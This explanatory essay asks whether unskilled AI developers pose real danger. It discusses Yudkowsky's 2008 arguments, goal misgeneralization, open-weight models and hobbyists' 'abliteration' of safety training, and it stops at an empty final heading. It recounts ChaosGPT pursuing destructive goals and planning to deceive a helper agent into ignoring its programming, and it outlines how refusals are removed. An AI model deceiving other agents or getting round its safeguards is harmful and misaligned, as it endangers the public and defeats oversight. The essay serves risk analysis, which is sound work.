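# Are unskilled AI developers dangerous, or do they mostly fail harmlessly?

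## What "unskilled", "developer" and "harmless failure" mean

An unskilled AI developer is someone who trains, modifies or assembles an AI system, or builds software with one, without the expertise the task normally requires. Hobbyists fit this definition, as do some students, small firms and criminals. A common view is that they pose little danger because people who cannot make an AI system safe cannot make it powerful either, so their projects fail harmlessly. This is more plausible for someone who starts from nothing than for someone who starts from a finished model that a large company spent a fortune to build.

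The answer depends on who counts as a developer. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, the early AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) described the people then trying to build artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, as "not even dangerous, as individuals". He worried only about the crowd of them pooling their partial successes. In that essay, a developer is someone designing a thinking machine from scratch. A teenager who downloads a finished model and retrains it over a weekend is also a developer, but such developers hardly existed in 2008, and applying Yudkowsky's verdict to them would take further argument. "Failure" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a program never runs or that it runs very well but does the wrong thing.

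### How an AI system comes about

Programmers build a modern AI model by setting up a large network of simple computing units, rather than writing it line by line. An automatic procedure then adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, called weights, until the network's outputs fit the training examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes the stages of this process.

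Pre-training accounts for most of the cost of a training run. Developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but doesn't respond to requests in a consistent way. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that keeps doing it spends far more. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth went on the final training runs of models it released, and the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million respectively in a year.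 According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the cost of training frontier models is growing 3.5-fold annually.

In post-training, developers show the base model worked examples of good answers, then reward outputs that human raters or automatic checks approve and penalise the others. Safety training is the part of post-training that makes the model refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It moves the weights towards whatever examples someone supplies, whether or not they make the model safer, and costs little compared with pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, and mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one.

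A company can then keep the weights on its own computers and sell access through a chat page or a programming interface, or it can publish them as an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. A hosted product may have safety training inside the weights, filters that block harmful inputs and outputs, and staff who watch for abuse. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the safety training. The company can't recall weights it has published, and their safeguards are easier to remove than those of a hosted model.

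A model by itself only turns input into output. It becomes an agent when it is connected to tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents as systems that "autonomously plan and act to accomplish complex goals", and lists four capabilities: perception, planning, memory and execution. The software that connects a model to its tools is called scaffolding. It passes the model's instructions to a browser or a file system and returns the result so the model can choose its next step. Whoever sets up the scaffolding decides what the agent can access, and doesn't need a data centre to set it up.

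### Who counts as a developer

Training a model from scratch is the hardest way to develop AI, though amateurs can do it on a small scale. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, scored slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-2 with a model that took about three hours and $73 to train. The original run in 2019 took a week and cost about $43,000. GPT-2 wrote fluent paragraphs but could not reliably follow an instruction, so an amateur who repeats Karpathy's method gets a model that is seven years out of date. By Karpathy's figures, the cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. That rate may well not hold for large models, but if it did, the cost of a $300 million training run would take a little over eleven years to fall to $10,000.

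A person who alters an existing model, by contrast, takes open weights or uses a hosting company's fine-tuning service, and continues the training with examples they choose. They start with all the capability the original developer paid to produce. This capability is borrowed, in the sense that the person could not have produced it and may not understand it.

Other people build or deploy something around a model without changing its weights. A company may build a customer service chatbot on another company's model, or a hobbyist may run an agent on a home computer. They too rely on capability that others built, and if the model runs on a host's servers, they rely on others for some of the safety as well. They add access to customers, passwords, files and money. Most of their mistakes are about that access, and a well-behaved model does not automatically correct them.

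The question also covers people who develop no AI but tell an AI tool to write ransomware or break into a website. The comforting view that people who cannot build a dangerous thing cannot do damage with one is partly about these users. A coding tool that builds the thing for them undermines that view, just as an open-weight model does. Using AI can also overlap with developing it, since someone who connects a coding agent to a program that scans websites for weaknesses has both used an agent and assembled one. The risk from these users should be measured by uplift, meaning how much more they can do with AI help than without it. The same measure applies to a novice who seeks AI help with a biological weapon.

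### Which skill is missing

People are unskilled at particular tasks rather than in general, and an AI developer can lack any of at least three kinds of skill. Capability skill is the ability to make a system that performs difficult tasks well. Safety skill is the ability to make a system behave as intended and to limit the damage when it does not. Operational skill covers the remaining work of keeping servers up, managing passwords and payments, making backups and, for a criminal, not getting caught.

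Even experts can have one of the first two kinds of skill without the other. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its early programming model Codex, gives a small example. When a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex tended to write worse code than it could. Telling it to write correct code helped a little but did not fix the problem, and making the model bigger, as capability skill would suggest, widened the gap between the code it wrote and the code it could write.

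Operational skill has a less predictable effect on the public. A would-be extortionist is less dangerous if they cannot keep a server running for a week, but a shopkeeper who launches a chatbot is more dangerous if they cannot set an access permission.

### Inert and capable failures

An inert failure leaves a system unable to do anything of consequence, while a capable failure leaves it able to act effectively, but towards the wrong ends or without limits. This distinction adapts one in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, but the researchers then moved it to random places. An agent that died or got stuck would have shown a failure of capability.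 Theirs generally avoided the obstacles competently but ran past the coin to the end of the level, because it had learned to move right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, so a developer who thinks of this fix can make it easily.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must have been able to pursue the intended goal in the new setting. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability. OpenAI's earlier *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* used a similar test. It counts a model as misaligned if the model gives one output when the user wants another, could have produced the one the user wanted, and could tell which of the two that was.

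According to Langosco and colleagues, failures of capability carry only the risk of "accidents due to incompetence". That risk is absent in a video game but may be large when an agent has access to a company's files. An agent that misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong folder has failed through lack of ability, but the folder is still deleted. A failure caused by incompetence is therefore harmless only if the system also has no means of affecting anything that matters.

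A capable failure does not need a steadily pursued wrong goal either. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into bias, the part that comes out the same way each time, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

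The incoherence score is calculated over a set of questions and runs from 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time to 1 for a model whose mistakes are all inconsistent. The researchers generally took at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, software repairs and safety tests. The longer the models reasoned and the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect failures that resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a misaligned goal. They tested professional developers' models on benchmarks, so their results don't measure how often amateurs' systems fail. The results still matter for defining harmless failure, because an incoherent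 agent can be capable enough for its individual commands to take effect, just as an industrial accident requires powerful machinery but no plan.

How much damage follows is a separate matter. Four grades cover it:

- **No effect.** The project never works, or it works badly and nobody relies on it.
- **Loss to the developer alone.** The developer wastes money or time, or loses their own files or accounts.
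- **Harm to others.** Customers' data leaks, a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, a thief extorts a business.
- **Harm that spreads.** The damage continues or multiplies without further effort from the developer, for instance because strangers copy an altered model or malicious software passes from machine to machine.

Capable failures can fall under any of the four. Inert ones normally stop at the second, but people may still get hurt if they rely on a system that does nothing, such as a smoke alarm with a dead battery. Such a case belongs under harm to others, and it counts against the idea that incompetence is harmless. The word "failure" is also harder to apply to criminals' tools, since a tool that does exactly what a thief wants has failed only from everyone else's point of view.

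### Three test cases

As a boy, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried to write a chatbot in a version of BASIC, a programming language for beginners. He wanted it to obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. Aaronson (2022) recalls in *Short letter to my 11-year-old self* that he quickly got stuck. An earlier account, quoted by Yudkowsky, gives his age as 12 and says he had finished the user interface and the code that broke sentences into pieces. He lacked only the part that was supposed to understand a question and give an intelligent, law-abiding answer. This was an inert failure, meaning that it had no effect. A child with the same idea today can fill the gap by calling somebody else's model, which lets the program converse but does not ensure that it obeys the laws. In 2022 Aaronson told his younger self that he was "still stuck",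 while spending a year at an AI company working on how to keep its systems from wreaking havoc.

In the second case, South Korean police accuse a man of leading a data-theft ring that used AI tools. 유 (2026), in *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취*, described him as someone without a computing degree, under a headline about "anyone can hack" becoming reality. 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*, reports that he studied arts and sports but worked at a security firm from 2019 to 2022, carrying out mock attacks. Any help he got from AI was therefore help to someone who had done the relevant task professionally, so his case is little evidence of what a real beginner could do. Credentials can also make people seem more capable than they are. Yudkowsky tells of having lunch with the well-qualified head of a corporate project to build general intelligence, and writing him off on learning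 that he was a creationist. That was a harsh inference from one lunch, but Yudkowsky's lesson that nobody had to pass a test before starting such a project doesn't depend on it.

The last case involves experts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers report that a coding mistake reversed the sign of the reward while they slept, and that they woke to a model producing "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Reversing a sign is a beginner's mistake, but this team had plenty of capability skill. It was a capable failure, yet the damage seems to have been limited to a spoiled training run and, presumably, an unpleasant shift for the hired raters, because the model was still in training. The same mistake in a model already answering the public would have ranked higher on the scale, whoever had made it.

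## The argument that incompetence makes AI projects harmless

Most of this argument comes from two essays Yudkowsky published in September 2008, though he accepted its conclusion only for individuals. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, he placed the people he had met at conferences on artificial general intelligence a step above the average attendee at a mainstream AI conference, but below leading researchers such as John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, and Peter Norvig, then research director at Google.

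Yudkowsky explained this by selection. In the early days someone as able as McCarthy would take on general intelligence because nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008 people of that ability knew what they could and couldn't do, and made their careers in narrower AI. That left general intelligence to people who did not see the difficulty. The creationist project head from Yudkowsky's lunch had funding and plenty of computing power, but like nearly everyone else in the field he had started writing code without first looking for a theory precise enough to keep a self-improving program stable. Yudkowsky therefore did not panic when yet another project promised general intelligence within five years.

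This verdict rests on Yudkowsky's impressions from conversation. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher then working on general intelligence, objected in the comments that Yudkowsky might be poor at recognising kinds of ability he lacked. Yudkowsky replied that he only needed to make gross distinctions, and that he had said these people couldn't have solved the problem alone, not that they couldn't contribute.

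Yudkowsky did worry about what unskilled developers could do together. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding, by keeping chance improvements and building on them. He guessed that a human engineer can do in a year what evolution does in about a million years. A community of unskilled developers might therefore stumble on a working AI by sharing the partial successes of their failed projects, and he expected they would have about as much control over it as evolution had over us.

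The second essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), is about Yudkowsky's time as an unskilled developer. In 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised they would have been disastrous, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. He refused to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him. He also rejected the excuse that he had no code ready to run and so had never come close, because he had "proposed and intended to build the gun", load it and pull the trigger.

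Both refusals seem right. His lack of skill probably did protect everyone else, but he hadn't chosen it as a precaution, and he would have had no warning when it stopped protecting them. Yudkowsky also says of his earlier arguments for pressing ahead that someone who doesn't know the rules can't work out the consequences of not knowing them.

Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, reports that in 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team at the Singularity Institute to build an AI that would surpass human beings, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute worked on a new programming language for the purpose, called Flare, and Yudkowsky wrote long papers on the design of a general mind. Garfinkel's impression is that later AI developers got little use out of this work, though he had not read all of the papers and was deliberately collecting Yudkowsky's bad predictions.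 The team never built the AI. This is a good example of a harmless failure because Yudkowsky was confident, had an organisation behind him and was following a plan that he later thought deadly.

### The five premises

A general argument that unskilled developers pose little danger needs more than these observations. It has five premises:

1. A developer's system is only as capable as the developer is skilled.
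2. When an unskilled developer fails, the system is inert.
3. People who mean harm but lack skill cannot get serious harm out of AI.
4. Developers who are bad at safety are also bad at capability.
5. Whatever harm remains is small and local.

The argument that incompetence makes AI projects harmless has some force because working designs are rare. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, points out that only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a car's atoms would give a working car, so nobody gets one by throwing parts together. A commenter under *Above-Average AI Scientists* applied the same reasoning to AI, writing that stumbling on a powerful one would be like accidentally creating a spaceship on a first attempt to fly.

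The claim that unskilled developers' failures are inert draws on the same intuition. Most mistakes in a complicated machine stop it from working rather than make it pursue the wrong goal competently. A car with a badly assembled engine, for example, usually doesn't run. The would-be criminal in the third premise would also struggle to get a system to work, and would then have to use it on someone without getting caught. As for the fifth premise, an amateur with no staff and few users can reach only a limited number of people.

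The fourth premise looks plausible because good engineers test their work and find out why it fails, and those habits help make an AI both capable and safe. Yudkowsky thought capability and safety were even more closely connected. When Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, challenged him in the comments on the second essay, Yudkowsky answered that doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI", and that making an AI safe is the same problem as making an AI, with large parts of the solution space ruled out.

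But if safety is a harder version of the capability problem, then anyone who can solve the safety problem can also build a capable system. It doesn't follow that anyone who fails at safety will also fail at capability, which is what the premise requires. A student who can't do the hard version of an exam question may still do the easy one. Legg thought that solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful general AI, so a team that insisted on doing safety first would probably not be the first to finish. If he was right, some developers will be able to build a powerful system before anyone can build a safe one.

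The five premises do different jobs, which a simple formula for the expected harm from one project makes clearer:

$$\text{expected harm} = p_a H_a + p_m H_m$$

Here $p_a$ is the probability that the project has a capable failure by accident, and $H_a$ is the average damage if it does. The probability that the developer means harm and achieves it is $p_m$, and $H_m$ is the average damage in that case. (The formula ignores people who get hurt by relying on a system that does nothing.)

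The conclusion follows if unskilled developers' failures are inert, so that $p_a$ is close to zero, and malicious people without skill can't use AI to cause serious harm, so that $p_m$ is close to zero. The formula doesn't include the claim that a system is only as capable as its developer is skilled, but that claim is the main reason for thinking both probabilities are low. Someone who gives it up needs another reason, such as that a finished model's safety training still works when an amateur uses the model.

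The argument relies on the claim that developers who are bad at safety are also bad at building capable AI. Without this claim, the argument still applies to a hobbyist who is bad at everything, but not to developers who lack only safety skill, such as a careless company with excellent engineers.

The argument can still succeed if all its other premises are false, as long as the remaining harm is small and local, because $H_a$ and $H_m$ then stay low. To defeat it, a critic has to show that unskilled developers cause harm, by accident or on purpose, and that this harm is more than small and local. The total harm matters as well as the damage from each project, since a very large number of small harms can add up to a large one.

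When Yudkowsky called individual researchers "not even dangerous", he was considering whether they could end the world. A stolen customer database or a chatbot that gives somebody fatal advice is minor by that standard, so his remark is not evidence that such harms are rare.

He also didn't think that a builder's lack of understanding was reassuring in itself. In the 2006 draft, he described a route to catastrophe in which researchers accumulate working algorithms without deeply understanding how the combined system works, yet believe it will be friendly. He called it a technical failure when an AI doesn't work the way its builder thinks it does, but a system that fails in this sense can still be very powerful.

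In the same draft, Yudkowsky warned about this comforting view. He imagined someone who builds a button and doesn't much care what it does, because they don't think it is powerful enough to hurt them. A developer who believes amateurs are harmless has the same reason not to check what their AI does.

### Where capability was supposed to come from

In 2008 it was reasonable to think that a system could be only as capable as its developer was skilled, given how Yudkowsky and others expected someone to build a general AI. In Garfinkel's summary, AI would have very little effect on the world until a small team with little computing power had a key insight. The team would write a program that would rewrite its own code and take over shortly afterwards. Yudkowsky described this with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement".

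In this picture, understanding is scarce, and the people in the basement must have it themselves. Without it they get nothing, however many computers they buy. Garfinkel thinks the picture was heavily influenced by the AI of the time, which was closer to ordinary programming than to today's machine learning. Programmers wrote the intelligence in by hand, so a program could hardly contain more than they had worked out.

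Yudkowsky also had reason to think that a weak team could not borrow the knowledge it lacked. In a debate on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, he argued that AI systems would have great difficulty trading knowledge with each other. There was no standard stock of knowledge that a developer could buy and plug in. If two AIs of different design each learned what an apple is, their concepts would in effect be in different languages, and a new system could learn about apples itself more easily than it could use another system's concept.

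In *Shared AI Wins*, his opponent, the economist Robin Hanson (2008), replied that this was true of visionaries' prototypes but not of commercial software, whose makers try hard to match standards and share sources. He thought AI would need a lot of accumulated content as well as good design. He wrote that "loners who start all over from scratch rarely beat established groups" if those groups can share their improvements.

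Both men thought a lone developer was unlikely to succeed, but they disagreed about whether one would have anything to borrow. Hanson came much closer to what happened, since an open-weight model is a huge stock of ready-made content. As Garfinkel notes, though, Hanson was not imagining anything like deep learning either.

The other assumption was that building an AI without understanding intelligence was impractical. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, another post from the debate, Yudkowsky listed ways people hoped to do it, such as running the best available neural networks on a supercomputer as fast as the brain, filling a computer with common-sense facts, or simulating evolution. He compared such plans to hitting the problem with a really big rock. He conceded that simulated evolution would work eventually, though it might take a computer the size of the Moon. He therefore considered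 understanding necessary in practice, though not in principle, because the substitutes would either fail or need far too much computing power.

A reader in *SEQ RERUN: Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a later discussion of the post, objected that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that beat other methods. The industry has since proved this reader right. Yudkowsky now describes AI in similar terms. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, he and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book that companies grow today's AI systems like organisms, and that the field still does not know how intelligence works.

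Amateurs who want to train a leading model from scratch are now held back by the expense rather than by the lack of a theory of the mind. Those who copy an existing model's weights need neither the money nor the theory.

Even in 2008 Yudkowsky did not think that a powerful AI would need brilliant builders. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, also from the debate, his default case was an unsafe AI "built by researchers with shallow insights". The AI becomes able to improve itself, does so haphazardly, and may end up with values that nobody chose, which it then makes permanent. The builders need only enough skill to start this process. This is hard to reconcile with his remark ten weeks earlier that such researchers were harmless as individuals, unless their insights count as borrowed from the community, which may be what he meant.

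He has also joked that the unskilled are harmless only temporarily. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* quotes his version, in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. That would be a drop of 12 points between 2008 and 2026, though the joke shouldn't be taken literally.

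Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book lends this argument some unexpected support. In a passage quoted in segyges's *Counting Arguments and AI*, they write that a superintelligence built by "any company or group" with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. On this view, the most skilled developers are the most dangerous, because they are the most likely to build a superintelligence and know no better than anyone else how to make it safe. An amateur who can't come close to building one is a minor worry by comparison. This view is still compatible with amateurs doing a great deal of ordinary damage.

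### ChaosGPT

The best-known case in favour of the argument is a stunt from April 2023 involving Auto-GPT, then a new open-source program that turned a language model into an agent. It used the model to break a user's goals into smaller tasks, search the web, save notes to files and start other AI agents as helpers. An unnamed user gave it five goals, which The Quint lists as wiping out the human race, ruling the world, spreading chaos, controlling people through manipulation, and living forever. The user called the result ChaosGPT and switched on "continuous mode", in which the agent keeps going without asking for approval. The screen displayed a warning that the agent might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorise.

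Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) describes what the agent, ChaosGPT, did. Its first plan was to find the most destructive weapons available. It searched Google and picked the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961, from a news article. It then planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers who liked destructive weapons. It also started a helper agent to do more research on weapons, but the helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT generated a plan to deceive the helper and tell it to ignore its programming. When this didn't work, it went back to searching Google. By the time Vice wrote about it, ChaosGPT had posted only two tweets, from an account with 19 followers.

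Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* attributed the failure to a lack of "both the intelligence and the means". The intelligence depended on the model, and agents like Auto-GPT struggled with long-term planning and repeated their own mistakes. Searching the web for the biggest bomb in history showed little planning. The means depended on what the user had connected, which seems to have been little more than a search engine, some files and a Twitter account. Safety training also contributed, though only in the helper. The goal was so ambitious that even a very able agent with the same tools would have had no obvious way to reach it.

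The case supports the third premise, that people who mean harm but lack skill can't use AI to cause serious harm, but only weakly, because it is a single run and the user, who posted it as a video, may well have meant no harm. It has little bearing on whether unskilled developers' failures are inert, because nothing had broken and the agent was pursuing the goals it was given, though badly.

ChaosGPT counts against the first premise. The user had not built the model or, as far as anyone has reported, written Auto-GPT. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes the agent as a modified version of Auto-GPT that ran GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official service. IFLScience's *An AI Program Is Currently Trying To Destroy Humanity* quotes Auto-GPT's makers as saying that their program ran on GPT-4, so it is not certain which model did the planning, but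 OpenAI made both. ChaosGPT was weak because the borrowed model was bad at this kind of task, and the user's own skill had very little to do with it. That weakness can't be relied on to last, because the user gets a better agent whenever somebody else releases a better model.

If someone repeated the experiment with a 2026 model, humanity would almost certainly survive again, but for partly different reasons. The clumsy planning would mostly be gone, because agents can now work through long tasks that Auto-GPT would have got lost in. The agent would still have no route from a laptop to a nuclear weapon, and any safeguards in the model would also limit it. A model on its developer's servers would probably refuse the five goals outright, and the company could close the account. A user who ran an open-weight model at home and had removed its safety training would face neither the refusal nor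 the account closure.

The less spectacular goals on the list, manipulating people and causing chaos, are more worrying because they don't require a bomb. An agent that writes working software and works on a task for hours could make some progress on both if its user gave it an email account and a little money. The user would need no more skill than ChaosGPT's user did in 2023.

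## Hobbyists who remove safety training from downloaded models

ChaosGPT could be no more capable than the models OpenAI offered in April 2023. Anyone who tries the same thing in December 2026 can download a free model that is only months behind the best. Whether the argument's first premise holds, that a system is only as capable as its developer is skilled, therefore depends on how good these models are and how much of their ability an amateur can use.

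### How much capability an amateur can borrow

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by the age of the closed models that the best open one can match. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. By that index, the best open-weight models trailed by four months on average between January and May 2026. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

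Other measurements give a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates the lag at roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests probably better reflect how well the model performs for users.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared open and closed models only on cybersecurity. AISI's July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put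 the gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

An open-weight model that lags closed models by a few months can still be much less capable when closed models are improving quickly. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

The largest open-weight models need more memory than a home computer has, though anyone can rent a bigger machine. In its latest estimate for home use, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks. If a 12-month lag still holds, a gaming computer in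 December 2026 can run a model comparable to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

A rough formula expresses what this does to the first premise. If $F(t)$ is the capability of the best closed model at time $t$, and $L$ is the lag for the hardware an amateur can afford, then

$$C_{\text{amateur}}(t) \approx F(t - L)$$

The amateur's skill does not appear on the right-hand side, so their system improves about as fast as the industry's best models even if the amateur learns nothing.

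Skill still makes some difference. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open models because its staff had not tried to get the most out of them, so an expert could presumably do better than a beginner with the same download. An expert would also be better at connecting the model to tools. But both advantages add to capability that a beginner already gets by downloading the model.

### Why refusals come off and abilities stay

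Safety training might still protect the public from an amateur who uses a downloaded model, but it changes the model much less than pre-training does. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" on top of a model's capabilities and rarely alters them. Someone who removes the wrapper gets back a model with all the knowledge it had before safety training.

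In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in the chat models they studied depended largely on a single pattern in the model's internal activity. Suppressing this pattern made the models comply with most requests they would otherwise have refused, and did little harm to their other abilities. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that the method requires no further training. Hobbyists nicknamed the method "abliteration".

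Removing a model's safety training at first required an understanding of how language models work internally. That changed around November 2025, when a free program reduced the job to a single command, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs. Hobbyists and others had published about 89 newly altered models a month over the previous 22 months. They published about 338 a month over the next four and a half months, and the number of people or groups making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

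The program probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for about 54% of new altered models in early 2026. People apparently made the rest, about 155 a month, in other ways, and that is still well above the old rate. But 10a Labs could not tell how 21% of the models in its survey were made, so the program's true share may be higher.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared earlier and later releases from several open-weight model families and did not find that refusals had become uniformly harder to remove in the later releases.

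### Who makes altered models and who downloads them

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, for signs that someone had tried to weaken or remove a language model's safety training. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories (folders that mostly hold one model each) on 1,303 accounts. Hugging Face had recorded 43.1 million downloads for them.

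That total is only a little higher than the 38.4 million downloads of one ordinary small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The altered models made up less than half a per cent of the more than 2 million models on the site. The number of users may be lower than the number of downloads, since someone who moves to a new machine may download the same model again. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of these models may have had little to do with danger.

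Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 original models that had been deliberately altered to remove safety training, and 8,164 compressed copies that other people had made so the models would run on home hardware. These figures are approximate because an AI model sorted the search results and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

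Most of the makers seem to be individuals or small teams, though Sokhansanj judged this largely from account names. In 10a Labs' data, 61% of makers had published only one altered model, while 22 makers had produced 31% of the original altered models. Copying was much more concentrated, with three accounts, one of them a student's, producing 52% of the compressed copies. Companies also take part. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a well-known maker to alter a model by the French company Mistral.

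This division of labour makes the average level of skill fairly unimportant, because a few skilled enthusiasts can supply everyone else. The person at the end of the chain only has to download a model that a company built and a stranger stripped of its safeguards. The spread of these models is also difficult to reverse. After 10a Labs had gathered its data, one of the three big copiers disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but other copies of those models remained in circulation.

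### How much ability the altered models keep

The early altered models were poor. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, found that two "uncensored" open models were worse than two of OpenAI's older Davinci models at generating malicious code and at creating phishing emails and websites, which trick people into giving away passwords. At that time, an amateur who wanted a model without limits had to accept a weak one, so the first premise would have looked more plausible.

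Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones on 50 unsafe prompts about topics such as fraud, disinformation and instructions for crimes. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs cites a preprint of the article that gave 74.1% for the altered models.) Larger altered models were no more compliant than smaller ones. The altered models rarely broke down. Only 0.6% of their responses were errors and 2.6% were nonsense, while the unaltered models produced neither.

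A model that complies can still be wrong. Fluent instructions for making an explosive count as compliance whether or not they would work. Sokhansanj's results therefore show that the altered models comply and write coherently, but they are little evidence of how useful the answers would be.

Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, tried to measure both willingness and knowledge. They took models from Meta's Llama-3 family, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that include a model's weights), and from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They tested each model before and after removing its safeguards. For knowledge they used a multiple-choice test of harmless questions on subjects related to weapons of mass destruction. For willingness they counted how often the model complied with openly dangerous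 requests. Multiplying the two gives what they call effective dangerous capability, and the increase in it when the safeguards come off is the safety gap:

$$\text{safety gap} = a_{\text{after}} \, c_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}} \, c_{\text{before}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of knowledge questions the model gets right and $c$ is the share of dangerous requests it complies with.

Removing the safeguards barely changed $a$, which on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Compliance was typically below 5% in the original models and rose to as much as 95% in the altered ones. If the smallest and largest models both complied with 95% of requests after alteration, they would score about 0.52 and 0.81. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so the gap between the original and altered models' scores grows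 with model size. The Qwen models followed the same pattern.

The formula gives weak models too high a score. The knowledge questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random would get a quarter of them right and, at 95% compliance, score 0.24. The formula also assumes that a model is as good at answering dangerous questions as harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the danger. They are also cautious about generalising from two families of models. The direction of the result is still hard to doubt, because a model that knows more can reveal more once it stops refusing.

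Anyone who tests a model only with its safeguards on will miss this growth. The large original models looked about as safe as the small ones because their better refusals hid their greater knowledge.

Dombrowski and colleagues also used harmless trivia questions to test how removing safeguards affected ordinary performance. Answers from models whose safeguards they had removed by fine-tuning were typically 10 to 30 percentage points worse, although larger models lost less. Abliteration hardly affected quality, so an amateur who chooses an abliterated model gives up very little performance.

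Large models are still harder to alter. FAR.AI's standard software could not alter the 405-billion-parameter model even on eight data-centre chips, so the team wrote a separate process for a compressed version. A hobbyist at home would not manage this. In 10a Labs' survey, 41% of the altered models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough for laptops and gaming computers.

### The harm on record

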